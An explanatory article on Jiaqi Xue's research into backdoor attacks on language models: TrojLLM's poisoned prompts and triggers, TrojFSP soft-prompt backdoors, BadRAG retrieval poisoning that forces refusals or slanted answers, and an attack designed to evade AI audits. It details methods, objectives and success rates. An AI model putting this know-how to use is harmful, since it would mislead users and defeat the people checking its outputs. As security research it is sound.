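# Jiaqi Xue and the TrojLLM Backdoor Attack on Language Models

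## Jiaqi Xue's research and what a backdoor attack is

Jiaqi Xue is a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida (UCF) who works on the security of machine learning. Much of that work concerns backdoors, or trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI system and that appear only when the input contains a particular signal. In *TrojLLM* (2023), Xue, Mengxin Zheng and colleagues hid a backdoor in the short written instruction that tells a language model what to do. They did this by sending the model text and reading its answers, without access to its internal workings. The attack worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, then leading commercial models.

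Xue earned a bachelor's degree at Chongqing University in 2022 and, according to Xue's CV, began doctoral study at UCF in January 2023 and received a master's degree there in May 2025. Xue's adviser is Qian Lou, an assistant professor who came to UCF from Samsung's AI research centre, according to his own page. Two TrojLLM co-authors worked at Samsung, and Xue interned at Samsung Research America from May to August 2024, studying attacks on language models and on systems that look up documents. An earlier version of Xue's CV also lists a spring 2022 internship at Kuaishou, the Chinese video company.

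Xue's homepage still says "3rd-year Ph.D. student", but the page dates from 2025. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026), a paper from February 2026, lists UCF as Xue's affiliation. It is unclear whether Xue has finished the doctorate since then.

### The course of the work

Xue's backdoor research began with images in November 2022, when *ESTAS* (Xue and Lou, 2022) planted a backdoor in an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other models to build on. TrojLLM applied the idea to language models in 2023. In 2024, TrojFSP dealt with backdoors in prompts made of learned numbers, *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) with backdoors in document collections, and BadFair with backdoors that act against chosen groups. Two other papers that year, SSL-Cleanse and CR-UTP, were on defence. Since 2025 most of Xue's publications have dealt with computing on encrypted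 data, and one with watermarks for AI-written text. Xue, Lou and others had already released a paper on encrypted neural networks in 2022.

Xue is first author of ESTAS, TrojLLM, BadRAG and BadFair, and of most of the encryption papers discussed below. Zheng and Xue are co-first authors of SSL-Cleanse. Zheng is first author of TrojFSP, and Xue is second. Lou is first author of CR-UTP, which lists Xue and Xin Liang as equal contributors. Other researchers publish under the same name, so the list on Xue's CV is the one to check against. It includes at least one unexpected paper, a 2021 study on classifying melanoma.

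The encryption papers use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it but is slow. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), which Xue led, reviews ten families of methods and finds three that can handle both arithmetic and comparisons ("is A larger than B?") without going back to the data's owner. One of them encrypts every bit separately and takes about 30 seconds to multiply two 16-bit integers. Another switches between two encryption schemes and takes 43.8 seconds for 6-bit inputs and 162.7 seconds for 8-bit ones. *DictPFL* (2025), also led by Xue, addresses the same problem in federated learning, where several parties train one model together and share only encrypted updates. It reduces the number of values that need encrypting.

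Mansour Al Ghanim is first author on the watermarking paper, and Xue is second. A common kind of watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and nudges the model towards the green ones. A detector then counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text should contain about 100 green words by chance, and 130 would be more than four standard deviations above that. Translation disturbs the count by replacing the words. In *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested four watermarks in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. All four were vulnerable to some form of translation attack, including the one designed to survive translation.

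### What a backdoor is

In a backdoor attack, someone might tamper with a program that labels film reviews positive or negative so that it labels any review containing the word "lantern" positive. The program still labels other reviews correctly, so the owner, who tests it on ordinary reviews, notices nothing. Anyone who knows the word can get a harsh review labelled positive by adding "lantern" to it.

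The word "lantern" is the trigger. In other attacks the trigger is a phrase, a sentence structure, a topic or a small patch in the corner of an image.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the system still handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the output the attacker wants. For a classifier, that output is a target label.

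Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy means much alone. A program that calls every review positive has a perfect attack success rate, but it gets half the ordinary reviews wrong on an evenly split test set, so nobody would keep it. Xue and colleagues saw this failure when they first tried a simple version of their attack against the language model RoBERTa-large. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, it reached 98.1% attack success but only 47.3% clean accuracy, which is worse than random guessing. On a news-sorting task with four topics, it got 26.1% of clean inputs right, which is about chance. The finished method scored 96.7% attack success and 93.7% clean accuracy on the film reviews. Its attack success was 1.4 points lower than the simple version's, but it produced a classifier that people might actually use.

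Xue and Lou had already set explicit goals for the two numbers in 2022. Clean accuracy should drop by less than about one percentage point compared with an untampered model, and attack success should exceed 99%. Meeting the first goal makes a backdoor hard to catch, because the model will look normal to a buyer who checks only accuracy.

### Backdoors and adversarial inputs

Someone has to plant a backdoor, whereas an adversarial input exploits a weakness that ordinary training left in an unaltered model.

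Xue and colleagues describe an example of the second kind in RobPI. An intruder wants a face-recognition system to accept a photograph as the administrator's. The system processes encrypted images, so its operator cannot see them. The intruder breaks the photograph down into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and adds a little of the coarsest one. If the system's confidence in the correct answer drops, the intruder keeps the change; if not, the intruder tries subtracting the pattern instead. The intruder then moves to the next finer pattern, usually with a smaller step, and continues until the system accepts the photograph as the administrator's. This search needed between a third and an eighth as many queries as similar earlier attacks.

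The defence in the same paper disrupts the attacker's comparison of successive answers by adding a little random noise to each output. If a change to the image moves the score by *A*, the attacker sees *A* + *σ*(*Δ*₂ − *Δ*₁), where the two *Δ*s are fresh draws from a standard normal distribution and *σ* sets the strength of the noise. When *A* is small compared with *σ*, the sign of that sum is nearly random, so the attacker often steps in the wrong direction. According to Xue and colleagues, the full defence cut attack success by about 92% and raised the number of queries an attacker needs more than tenfold.

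This kind of noise doesn't obviously help against a backdoor, because the attacker already knows the trigger and doesn't need to search for it. The remedy for a backdoor is to find the tampered part and replace it.

The distinction between adversarial and backdoor attacks is not always clear, and TrojLLM has features of both. Its first stage finds a word that misleads the model even with an unaltered prompt, which is an adversarial attack. Its second stage alters the prompt. Xue and colleagues count the altered prompt as a backdoor because a prompt, once chosen for a task, stays fixed and acts much like extra model parameters. That seems a fair extension of the term, since the victim has adopted a component that someone else tampered with.

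### Prompts and access

A prompt in this literature is the instruction placed around the input. One of its two forms, the discrete prompt, consists of ordinary words or word pieces, so anyone can read it, type it into any model and post it on a website. It may not make sense, however, because an automatic search for the best-performing prompt often produces a string of words that no person would write.

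A soft prompt is a set of vectors, or lists of numbers, given directly to a language model instead of words. The model normally produces such vectors itself by converting each word piece it reads. Training adjusts the soft prompt's vectors until the model does the task well. Soft prompts can perform well, but people cannot read them, and vectors tuned for one model do not work in another. The usual tuning method also requires the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would change the output.

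An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, compute its gradients and use them to choose each adjustment. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. Companies that sell a model through a programming interface give customers black-box access, and some interfaces return only an answer, without the model's probabilities. Discrete prompts are hard to attack with black-box access because words cannot change by small amounts and the attacker has no gradient to follow. Trying every combination is impractical because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the prompt and trigger.

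An attacker can also have more access to one part of a system than to another. BadRAG targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The attacker in that paper knows nothing about the language model but has white-box access to the retriever, which selects the passages. Xue and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that popular retrievers are free to download. The assumption is reasonable for systems that use those retrievers, but much weaker for a company that keeps its own retriever private.

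### Where a backdoor can sit

Xue's papers cover four places, and in each the victim takes in something that another party supplied.

The most visible place to hide a backdoor is a text prompt. An attacker uploads a rigged prompt to a prompt-sharing site, and a user downloads it because it performs well. The attack doesn't change the user's model. A tuned soft prompt, the kind TrojFSP attacks, is even harder for the user to inspect because it consists only of numbers.

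An attacker can plant a passage in a document collection without having any dealings with the victim. The attacker posts the passage on Wikipedia or Reddit and waits for someone to gather it into a downloadable collection. The model and the prompt stay the same, and the backdoor takes effect when a question on the chosen topic retrieves the planted passage.

The model's weights are the traditional place, and ESTAS shows how a backdoor gets into them. Many image encoders learn from unlabelled pictures. The training program makes randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each picture and teaches the network to give copies of the same picture similar vectors. Xue and Lou make three copies. Two of them train the network as usual, which preserves clean accuracy. The third gets a trigger patch, and the network learns to give it a vector close to that of a single target picture, in their example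 a toy terrier. The training objective adds these aims together:

*L* = *L*ₛ + *λ*₁*L*_G + *λ*₂*L*_L

Here *L*ₛ is the ordinary loss, and *L*_G and *L*_L measure the distance between the patched copy and the terrier at two different depths of the network. The weights *λ* set how much the attack counts. The attack also pastes the patch on after the cropping. Earlier attacks pasted it on before, so the network learned from clipped and recoloured patches but was given an intact one in use. Any classifier later built on the finished encoder inherits the fault and labels any picture with the patch as a toy terrier.

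Xue and Lou report an attack success rate above 99% for ESTAS. Earlier attacks that only put altered pictures into the training data reached at most 42.1% on a 100-class image set. This comparison somewhat favors ESTAS, because its attacker runs the whole training process. BadEncoder is a closer comparison because its attacker also controls training. With one randomly chosen target picture, BadEncoder had only about an 8% chance of exceeding 90% attack success.

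### Stated views on risk

The clearest statements on risk in papers Xue co-wrote are in the discussion sections of TrojLLM and BadRAG. TrojLLM has seven authors and BadRAG has six, so these statements should not be taken as Xue's personal opinion. Xue and colleagues write in TrojLLM that their findings could alert system administrators, developers and policymakers to weaknesses in "healthcare, finance, and other high-stakes areas", and could lead to better defences. A year later, BadRAG makes nearly the same statement about retrieval systems.

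Both warnings go beyond the experiments. TrojLLM's tests covered sentiment, subjectivity and news topics, and BadRAG's covered question answering and summaries. Neither attack was tested on a working hospital or banking system. It is plausible that the attacks would work on such systems, since the same models and retrievers serve many purposes, but this is an inference.

The papers also differ on who the attacker might be. In ESTAS, it may be the service provider itself, releasing a rigged encoder to the public. RobPI assumes that the provider follows the rules because it has a reputation to lose, and that the threat comes from its many customers, since "it suffices that one behaves maliciously". These assumptions suit different problems, and a company that uses outside models and also serves the public would have to worry about both threats.

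Xue and colleagues released TrojLLM's source code along with the paper. They argue for publication on the grounds that defenders need to understand the attack, and they sketch a possible defence. In the discussion section, they do not weigh this against how an attacker could use the same code.

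## TrojLLM: a backdoor in a text prompt

### The attacker and the goal

*TrojPrompt* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the TrojLLM paper, assumes that the attacker is an ordinary customer of a language-model service. The attacker has black-box access and, in most of the experiments, can see the probability the model gives to each label. The attacker also has 16 labelled examples of each class for the search and 16 more of each for checking the result, so an attack on a positive-or-negative classifier uses 64 sentences.

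The attacker builds the rigged prompt from these and posts it on a prompt-sharing site such as Riku.AI or PromptSource. The paper calls the trigger "universal" because the same word works on many different inputs.

Older backdoor methods, which add altered examples to the training data, work poorly when data is this scarce. Xue and colleagues tried three of them on a set of product reviews with 32 training examples. One inserted rare words such as "cf", another rewrote sentences into an unusual structure, and the third swapped in synonyms. With all three, adding more altered examples raised attack success but sharply reduced clean accuracy.

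TrojLLM searches for the prompt and trigger directly. Its goal is to choose a prompt *p* and a trigger *τ* that maximise

Σ *R*( *f*(*p*, *x*), *y* ) + Σ *R*( *f*(*p*, *τ*, *x*), *y*\* )

Here *f* is the model's response, and *R* scores how well that response matches a label. The first sum runs over ordinary inputs *x* and rewards the correct label *y*. The second runs over inputs with the trigger added and rewards the attacker's label *y*\*.

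There are too many combinations of prompt and trigger to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, or tokens, about the size GPT-2 uses, a four-token prompt and a one-token trigger can be combined in about 3 × 10²³ ways. Using a learning program to search for both at once also failed. On the SST-2 film reviews, with RoBERTa-large as the victim, it reached 76.1% clean accuracy and 52.9% attack success. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, take 50% as the chance level of attack success when there are two classes, so by that standard the trigger barely worked.

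The likely reason is that the two searches interfere with each other. Changing one token of a prompt can change how the model responds to everything after it, so a trigger that works with one prompt may do nothing with the next. Raising one of the two sums can also lower the other. Xue and colleagues write that searching for the prompt and trigger together often gives high attack success and low accuracy, but their results show that pattern only in the simple version, where they fixed the trigger in advance, searched for the prompt alone, and got clean accuracy no better than guessing.

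### Searching in stages

TrojLLM first finds an accurate prompt, then keeps that prompt fixed while it looks for a trigger, and finally adds tokens to the prompt to make the trigger stronger.

Each search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. Here the program is distilGPT-2, a small language model with 82 million parameters, which proposes a prompt one token at a time. The attacker sends the finished prompt to the victim model with the training examples and computes a reward from the answers. The attacker uses this reward to train only a small network inserted near distilGPT-2's output, so the training takes little compute.

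The reward depends on a margin, *D*, which is the probability of the wanted label minus the highest probability of any other label:

*R* = *η*₁^(1−*s*) · *η*₂^*s* · *D*

The switch *s* is 1 when *D* is positive and 0 otherwise, so the formula multiplies the margin by *η*₂ when the model gives the target label and by *η*₁ when it doesn't. The paper sets *η*₁ to 180 and *η*₂ to 200. Suppose a candidate trigger gives the target label a probability of 0.8 and the other label 0.2. The margin is 0.6 and the reward is 200 × 0.6 = 120. If the probabilities are instead 0.4 and 0.6, the margin is −0.2 and the reward is 180 × −0.2 = −36.

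The two weights are so close that the margin provides most of the useful information. A trigger that raises the target label's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 does not change the model's answer, but its reward improves from −144 to −36, so the program can detect progress.

TrojLLM also has a variant for services that return an answer without probabilities. The attacker can't compute a margin from these answers, so they can only reward a candidate for producing the wanted label. This signal is much coarser, because a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. With 32 examples, a candidate's score can only be a whole number from 0 to 32.

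During the prompt search, the wanted label is the correct one, and the search produces a two-token prompt that the paper calls the prompt seed. During the trigger search, the wanted label is the attacker's, and the reward counts only inputs that contain the trigger. This search cannot harm clean accuracy, because the prompt stays the same and ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger.

In the last stage, TrojLLM alters the prompt by appending tokens to the seed, usually two. It keeps the seed because searching for a whole new prompt would risk breaking the trigger. The program that proposes the tokens starts from what it learned in the first search. Its reward now uses the sum of two margins, one for the correct label on a clean input and one for the attacker's label on a triggered input. The reward can be high even when one margin is negative. For example, a clean margin of −0.1 and an attack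 margin of 0.9 add up to 0.8 and earn a reward of 160, although the model got the clean input wrong. Clean accuracy mostly held up in the experiments despite this, probably because the prompt still contained the accurate seed.

### Results

The first version of the paper tested nine models from the BERT, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. The conference version by Xue and colleagues covers eight, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both use five classification datasets: SST-2 and MR (film reviews), CR (product reviews), Subj (sentences labelled subjective or objective) and AG's News (news in four topics). The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success on RoBERTa-large, in per cent.

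| Dataset | Prompt and trigger together | Prompt only, trigger fixed in advance | Accurate prompt, then trigger | Full method, with added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 76.1 / 52.9 | 47.3 / 98.1 | 91.9 / 93.7 | 93.7 / 96.7 |
| MR | 69.0 / 54.8 | 57.7 / 93.8 | 89.2 / 86.7 | 88.3 / 95.2 |
| CR | 73.1 / 60.3 | 54.0 / 94.5 | 88.7 / 90.1 | 88.4 / 95.9 |
| Subj | 61.4 / 60.7 | 51.6 / 97.4 | 83.1 / 94.3 | 83.4 / 98.0 |
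| AG's News | 58.3 / 27.4 | 26.1 / 93.9 | 80.4 / 94.2 | 82.9 / 98.6 |

GPT2-large gave similar results, with 89.5% clean accuracy and 98.4% attack success on SST-2. For GPT-4 the figures were 87.9% and 96.8%.

A single-token trigger was enough for the four datasets of short sentences. News items are about twice as long, and Xue and colleagues used three tokens there. They also measured how attack success on AG's News depends on the length of the trigger and the number of tokens added to the prompt:

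| Trigger length | No added tokens | One added token | Two added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 46.9% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 98.0% | 98.8% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 80% and 83% throughout. Adding two tokens to the prompt helped a two-token trigger about as much as a third trigger token would have. This is useful to an attacker, who would rather hide extra tokens in the prompt than in every triggered message.

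Prompts and triggers also worked on models other than the one used to find them. A pair found on RoBERTa-base had a 98.3% attack success rate there and 98.7% on the larger RoBERTa-large. A pair found on RoBERTa-large fell from 96.7% there to 91.9% on the smaller RoBERTa-distil. An attacker could therefore search on a small model and attack a larger one. Both examples stay within the RoBERTa family, though, and an unrelated commercial model would be a harder test.

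In one experiment beyond classification, GPT-2-xl rewrote sentences to change their style, using lines from Shakespeare and modern versions of them. Automatic scorers graded each output for content, style and fluency. The attacker wanted the trigger to lower the style score without affecting the other two. With the poisoned prompt, the trigger cut the average style score over 1,400 test inputs from 65.5 to 32.5, while content and fluency scores barely changed. With a clean prompt, the same trigger lowered the style score only from 67.2 to 66.8.

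### Comparison with earlier prompt attacks

Xue and colleagues compare TrojLLM with several earlier attacks on prompt-based systems. BToP plants its backdoor in the model's weights. PPT and BadPrompt tune soft prompts and need gradients. Like TrojLLM, PromptAttack works on discrete prompts, but it uses gradients and does not steer the model towards a chosen label.

In a comparison on SST-2, PPT reached 100% attack success with a one-token trigger, but it used 60,613 training examples. BadPrompt reached 97.1% with 32 examples and a trigger of at least three tokens, while TrojLLM reached 96.7% with 32 examples and one token. BToP reached 33.4%. TrojLLM came close to the best few-shot result with much less access to the model. The paper's claim to the first black-box backdoor attack on discrete prompts is based on that difference in access.

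### How much the poisoned prompt adds

On SST-2, the attack's success comes mostly from the trigger, so it is closer to an adversarial input than to a backdoor. With RoBERTa-large and an untampered prompt, the trigger succeeded 93.7% of the time, and poisoning the prompt added three points. Across the ten combinations of dataset and model, poisoning the prompt added an average of 4.1 points.

The added tokens matter much more when the trigger is short relative to the text. With the two-token trigger on news, they raised attack success by 24 points. The style-transfer test is the best evidence for a true backdoor, because there the trigger had almost no effect without the poisoned prompt.

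Even where the trigger works alone, the attacker found it with one particular prompt in place, so it is uncertain how well the trigger would work if the victim wrote a different prompt. Hill, Parla and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking to Build*, a survey of prompt-based attacks, describe TrojLLM's triggers as universal, meaning that they work across many prompts. The TrojLLM paper defines "universal" as working across many inputs.

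The choice of trigger words raises another doubt. The published triggers for SST-2 include "Thank", "enhances" and "Join", and the labels are "great" and "terrible". The paper doesn't state which label was the target, but it describes the trigger search as "identifying words indicative of the targeted label", so the target was probably "great". If so, the attack makes reviews look positive by adding a positive word, which is partly what a sentiment classifier is supposed to respond to.

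This doesn't explain the whole effect, because one friendly word should not outweigh an entire hostile review. Even if attack success counts every test review, including the half that were already positive, a rate of 96.7% would mean that about 93% of the negative reviews came out positive. But the result would be more convincing if "Thank" made the model label positive reviews "terrible". The test on news topics has a similar problem, since three words about sport could sway a topic classifier without a backdoor.

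It can also be hard to tell a planted trigger from an accidental one. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition to recover triggers that the organisers had hidden in language models. Entrants were much better at finding strings that produced the forbidden outputs than at finding the ones the organisers had planted. The best methods recovered about 16% of the planted strings, roughly the same as a simple baseline of random sentences. A defender who discovers that "Thank" flips a classifier's answer would likewise be unsure whether anyone had planted it.

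### Whether anyone would use the prompt

The poisoned prompts are four tokens long and don't read as instructions. They mix words such as "Movie", "Reviewer" and "Rating" with others such as "Cube", "Tube" and "shirts". Many end in an adverb like "absolutely", perhaps because the model's next word has to be "great" or "terrible". A reader would notice that no person wrote such a prompt but wouldn't see a backdoor in it.

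In 2023 that was less suspicious than it sounds, because people did use machine-made prompts with models such as RoBERTa, which were not trained to follow instructions. But GPT-4 users can just describe the task. Zhang and colleagues measured 96.0% accuracy for GPT-4 on a sample of SST-2 with an ordinary instruction and a few worked examples, about eight points higher than with TrojLLM's poisoned prompt. The samples differed, so the gap is approximate. Still, the attack depends on someone choosing the poisoned prompt, and a user who compared the two would have little reason to choose it.

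### The proposed defence

Xue and colleagues suggest detecting poisoned prompts by removing tokens and measuring accuracy on clean inputs. Accuracy should drop sharply if a short prompt is clean, because every token matters, but hold fairly steady if the prompt is poisoned, because the appended tokens serve mainly the attack. The defender then trims a suspicious prompt until accuracy falls. The researchers also mention two existing repair methods, pruning and distillation, which change the model itself.

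They report no measurements of this defence, such as how many poisoned prompts it catches or how many clean ones it wrongly flags. False alarms seem likely with ordinary written instructions, which often contain words that can be removed without lowering accuracy. The defender also needs labelled examples to measure accuracy, and an attacker who knew about the test could try to append tokens that help on clean inputs. On AG's News, with a three-token trigger, adding two tokens raised clean accuracy from 80.4% to 82.9%, even though nobody was trying to evade the test.

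The paper's own results imply a bigger weakness in the defence. Successful trimming returns the prompt to its seed, but the trigger was found with that seed and would still often work. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, perfect trimming would lower attack success only from 96.7% to 93.7%. With a two-token trigger on news, it would lower attack success from 94.4% to 70.3%. Because the model remains vulnerable after the poison is removed from the prompt, a defender would also need to filter or resist the trigger.

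### Later work on backdoored prompts

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted TrojLLM in 2023. No outside group appears to have published a replication of the attack, or a test of it on models from 2025 or 2026. Hill and colleagues describe the attack in their survey but did not run it. Later researchers have mostly used a simpler approach, which became possible as models got better at following instructions.

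Zhang and colleagues wrote the backdoor into the prompt in plain English. Their instruction describes the task and then adds a rule that any sentence containing the trigger must get a certain label. On SST-2 this gave GPT-4 a 100% attack success rate, with clean accuracy unchanged at about 96%. The attack worked whether the target label was positive or negative, while TrojLLM leaves open whether its own attack works for both. The attacker needs no search or training. The trigger can be any word, a topic, or a kind of sentence, such as one that opens with "when" or "if".

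A rule in plain English is easy to spot if anyone reads it, so Zhang and colleagues assume a different victim who uses a customised chatbot, such as one of OpenAI's GPTs, whose maker keeps its instructions secret. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes a similar setup where the attacker hides the rule in a system prompt and reinforces it with rigged examples.

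The company that hosts such chatbots can still read the instructions, and AI models now make this inspection easy. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a set of backdoored instructions to audit. In each of five runs, it flagged every instruction with the plain-English kind of backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had introduced. It flagged none of the clean versions. Chen and colleagues then built an attack to evade such audits. One language model writes a backdoored instruction, the target model rates how suspicious and effective it is, and the first model revises it. In some tests, every instruction produced this way escaped detection.

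This kind of auditor looks for suspicious rules, but a TrojLLM prompt contains no rules. GPT-5.4 might pass it as harmless or reject it as gibberish, and no one seems to have published a test of which it would do.

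## Backdoors in tuned prompts and in retrieved documents

An auditor can read a text prompt like TrojLLM's, but a customer who receives a soft prompt can judge it only by how well it works. *TrojFSP* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) showed how a malicious service could exploit this. The paper appeared at NAACL, a language-processing conference, in 2024.

### A soft prompt from a malicious service

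In the TrojFSP scenario, a customer chooses an open language model, sends a service a few labelled examples, and asks for a soft prompt that adapts the model to a task. The service can download the same model, so it has white-box access. It trains a backdoored prompt of 20 vectors and returns it to the customer. The attack leaves the model unchanged, so a scan of its weights would not reveal the backdoor.

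The trigger is a sentence structure. A paraphrasing program rewrites a sentence to fit a template, for example by moving a reviewer's verdict from the end to the beginning. Filters that look for out-of-place words miss this kind of trigger because the rewritten sentence has none.

As with TrojLLM, the attacker's main difficulty is a shortage of data. With 16 examples per class, ordinary backdoor training on the SST-2 film reviews gave RoBERTa-large 94.1% attack success but only 56.5% clean accuracy, compared with 78.1% for a prompt without a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced classes, overfitting, and a prompt that behaves much the same with or without the trigger.

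The service teaches the backdoor by copying examples from the non-target class, adding the trigger and giving the copies the target label, which unbalances the classes. Eight copies leave the target class with 24 examples and the other class with 16, so the prompt learns to favour the target label. Making fewer copies weakens the attack. When the service copied only a tenth of the examples, attack success was 35.4%.

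TrojFSP instead gives less weight to the target class's genuine examples. Suppose there are *n* classes, the service copies a fraction *α* of each non-target class, and each genuine target example counts with weight *β*. The classes balance when

*β* + *α*(*n* − 1) = 1

With two classes and *α* = *β* = ½, the 16 genuine examples count as 8, and the 8 triggered copies bring the total back to 16. With five classes and the same *β*, *α* is ⅛, so two triggered copies come from each of the other four classes.

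Overfitting occurs because 20 vectors contain far more numbers than 32 examples can determine. The loss on new sentences was 50% to 85% higher than on the training sentences. TrojFSP therefore poisons only one of the 20 vectors. To choose it, the service multiplies each vector by a scaling factor and calculates how much a small change in that factor would affect the loss on clean examples. It then poisons the vector with the smallest effect, since the task depends on that vector least. Poisoning all 20 vectors gave 100% attack success but only 64.2% clean accuracy.

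The last change concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the others. With ordinary backdoor training, the poisoned prompt got about as much attention from clean sentences as from triggered ones. TrojFSP adds a term to the training objective that lowers the poisoned vector's attention on clean sentences and raises it on triggered ones. The term uses the largest attention value instead of the sum, because one large value can change the answer even if all the others are small.

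The table shows how the changes add up on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt | 78.1% | not reported |
| Ordinary backdoor training | 56.5% | 94.1% |
| Balanced classes | 68.3% | 81.4% |
| Balanced classes, one poisoned vector | 75.1% | 93.5% |
| Full method, with the attention term | 77.5% | 99.3% |

Balancing the classes lowered attack success by almost 13 points, but the other two changes more than made up for the loss. Across five datasets and three models, attack success ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. But the attack needs a minimum amount of data. With 8 examples per class, attack success on SST-2 dropped to 79.8%.

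It is less clear why a customer would want the product. TrojLLM's poisoned text prompt reached 93.7% clean accuracy on the same reviews with the same model, about 16 points more than the soft prompt without a backdoor. With 128 examples per class, that soft prompt still reached only 82.1%. Customers could also tune a soft prompt themselves, since the experiments needed only two consumer graphics cards.

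As a defence, Zheng and colleagues suggest deleting the least important vectors from a suspicious prompt. This cut attack success from 99.3% to 40.9% on RoBERTa-large and from 99.6% to 53.1% on Google's T5-Base, and lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points on each. They conclude that better defences are needed, but it is unclear how much of the remaining 40.9% comes from the backdoor. A prompt without a backdoor also mislabels about a fifth of sentences, and about 50% would be expected by chance if the test included sentences from the target class. Zheng and colleagues don't report the attack success rate for a prompt without a backdoor, which is needed to tell how much the backdoor contributes.

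### How BadRAG gets a passage retrieved

A rigged soft prompt reaches only people who order one, whereas BadRAG's planted passages can reach anyone whose document collection includes them.

The retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors and scores each passage by its similarity to the question. The attacker wants a passage that scores high for questions on one topic and low for all others. Xue and colleagues begin by collecting terms that often appear in writing about the topic, such as "Trump" and "Red States" for the US Republican Party. Each term serves as a trigger. They then search for a passage that minimises this loss, averaged over a set of sample questions:

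*L* = −log [ *e*^*s*(*q*+*τ*) / ( *e*^*s*(*q*+*τ*) + Σ *e*^*s*(*q*ᵢ) ) ]

Here *s* is the similarity between the passage and a question, *q*+*τ* is a question with the trigger added, and the *q*ᵢ are ordinary questions. If there is one ordinary question, and the passage has a similarity of 5 to both it and the triggered question, the loss is 0.69. If the similarity to the ordinary question falls to 2, the loss drops to 0.05. The purpose of this "contrastive" design is to penalize a passage that matches every question.

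The attacker starts with a row of blank tokens and replaces them one at a time, using the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacement will help. This requires white-box access to the retriever. The attacker then attaches the resulting short, meaningless string to a readable text meant for the language model.

A topic has many triggers, and one passage rarely matches them all. When Xue and colleagues optimised passages for all the triggers at once, 10 passages matched 29.6% of triggered questions and 200 matched 71.5%. They got much better results by first making one passage per trigger and grouping the passages with similar vectors. They then started a new search from each group's central passage, averaging the loss over that group's triggers. Ten of these merged passages matched 98.2% of triggered questions.

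That figure is for Contriever, a freely available retriever. The next table shows how often a planted passage was the top result for a triggered question across three retrievers and three question sets.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| ANCE | 61.6% | 16.3% | 63.9% |
| DPR | 13.9% | 22.8% | 21.6% |

For questions without a trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.21%. DPR was trained on Natural Questions and ANCE on MS MARCO, and each resisted the attack best on its own training set. Contriever had no such training. Training on similar questions may therefore offer some protection, although three retrievers are too few to establish this. Any protection weakens if the system retrieves more passages. With DPR on SQuAD, a planted passage was among the top 50 for 91.4% of triggered questions.

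### Refusals and slanted answers

BadRAG causes refusals by exploiting a model's safety training. The planted passage falsely indicates that the retrieved material is private, so the model declines to answer. GPT-4 refused 74.6% of triggered questions from Natural Questions, compared with 0.01% of clean ones, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 19.1%. Claude 3 Opus refused 99.5%, which Xue and colleagues attribute to stronger safety training. GPT-4 refused only 2.4% of the time when the passage simply told it to ignore the retrieved text.

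To slant answers, the attacker plants real news articles that are accurate but one-sided. GPT-4's share of negative answers rose from 0.22% to 72.0% for questions about Donald Trump, from 3.0% to 79.2% for TikTok, and from zero to 29.7% for Chinese people and topics. The method also raised the share of positive answers about Trump from 65.5% to 94.8%. Passages written to be negative produced negative answers only 4.2% of the time, perhaps because GPT-4 recognised them as malicious.

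ChatGPT graded the sentiment of each answer from −5 to +5, and any score below zero counted as negative. The 72% is therefore the share of answers that leaned against Trump, however slightly. A separate quality rating fell only from 7.56 to 7.31 out of 10, so a user would probably see nothing wrong. In a sense the model worked as intended, since it summarised the critical articles it received, and this makes the attack hard to prevent by training the model.

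The refusal tests were less realistic because Xue and colleagues inserted political terms at random into unrelated questions, which real users would not do. The tests of slanted answers used natural questions written by ChatGPT, and the results suggest that retrieval also works on such questions, at least in a small collection.

The size of the collection is uncertain. The paper describes 10 planted passages as 0.04% of the collection, which implies about 25,000 passages. That fits SQuAD, with 23,215 passages, and the Wikipedia collections listed for the open-ended tests, with 22,700 and 30,300. But the paper uses the same percentage for Natural Questions, which it lists at 2.6 million passages, and 10 passages would be only about 0.0004% of those. Either the researchers searched the full collection and the attack needed a far smaller share of planted passages than they state, or they searched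 a reduced one, where the planted passages competed with far fewer others than they would in practice.

### PoisonedRAG and the cost of aiming at a topic

*PoisonedRAG* is simpler and targets individual questions. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants several texts supporting that answer. In the black-box version, each text contains the question itself, so that the retriever selects the text, and a passage written by a language model to support the false answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) report a 90% success rate when the attacker plants five texts per question in a collection of millions.

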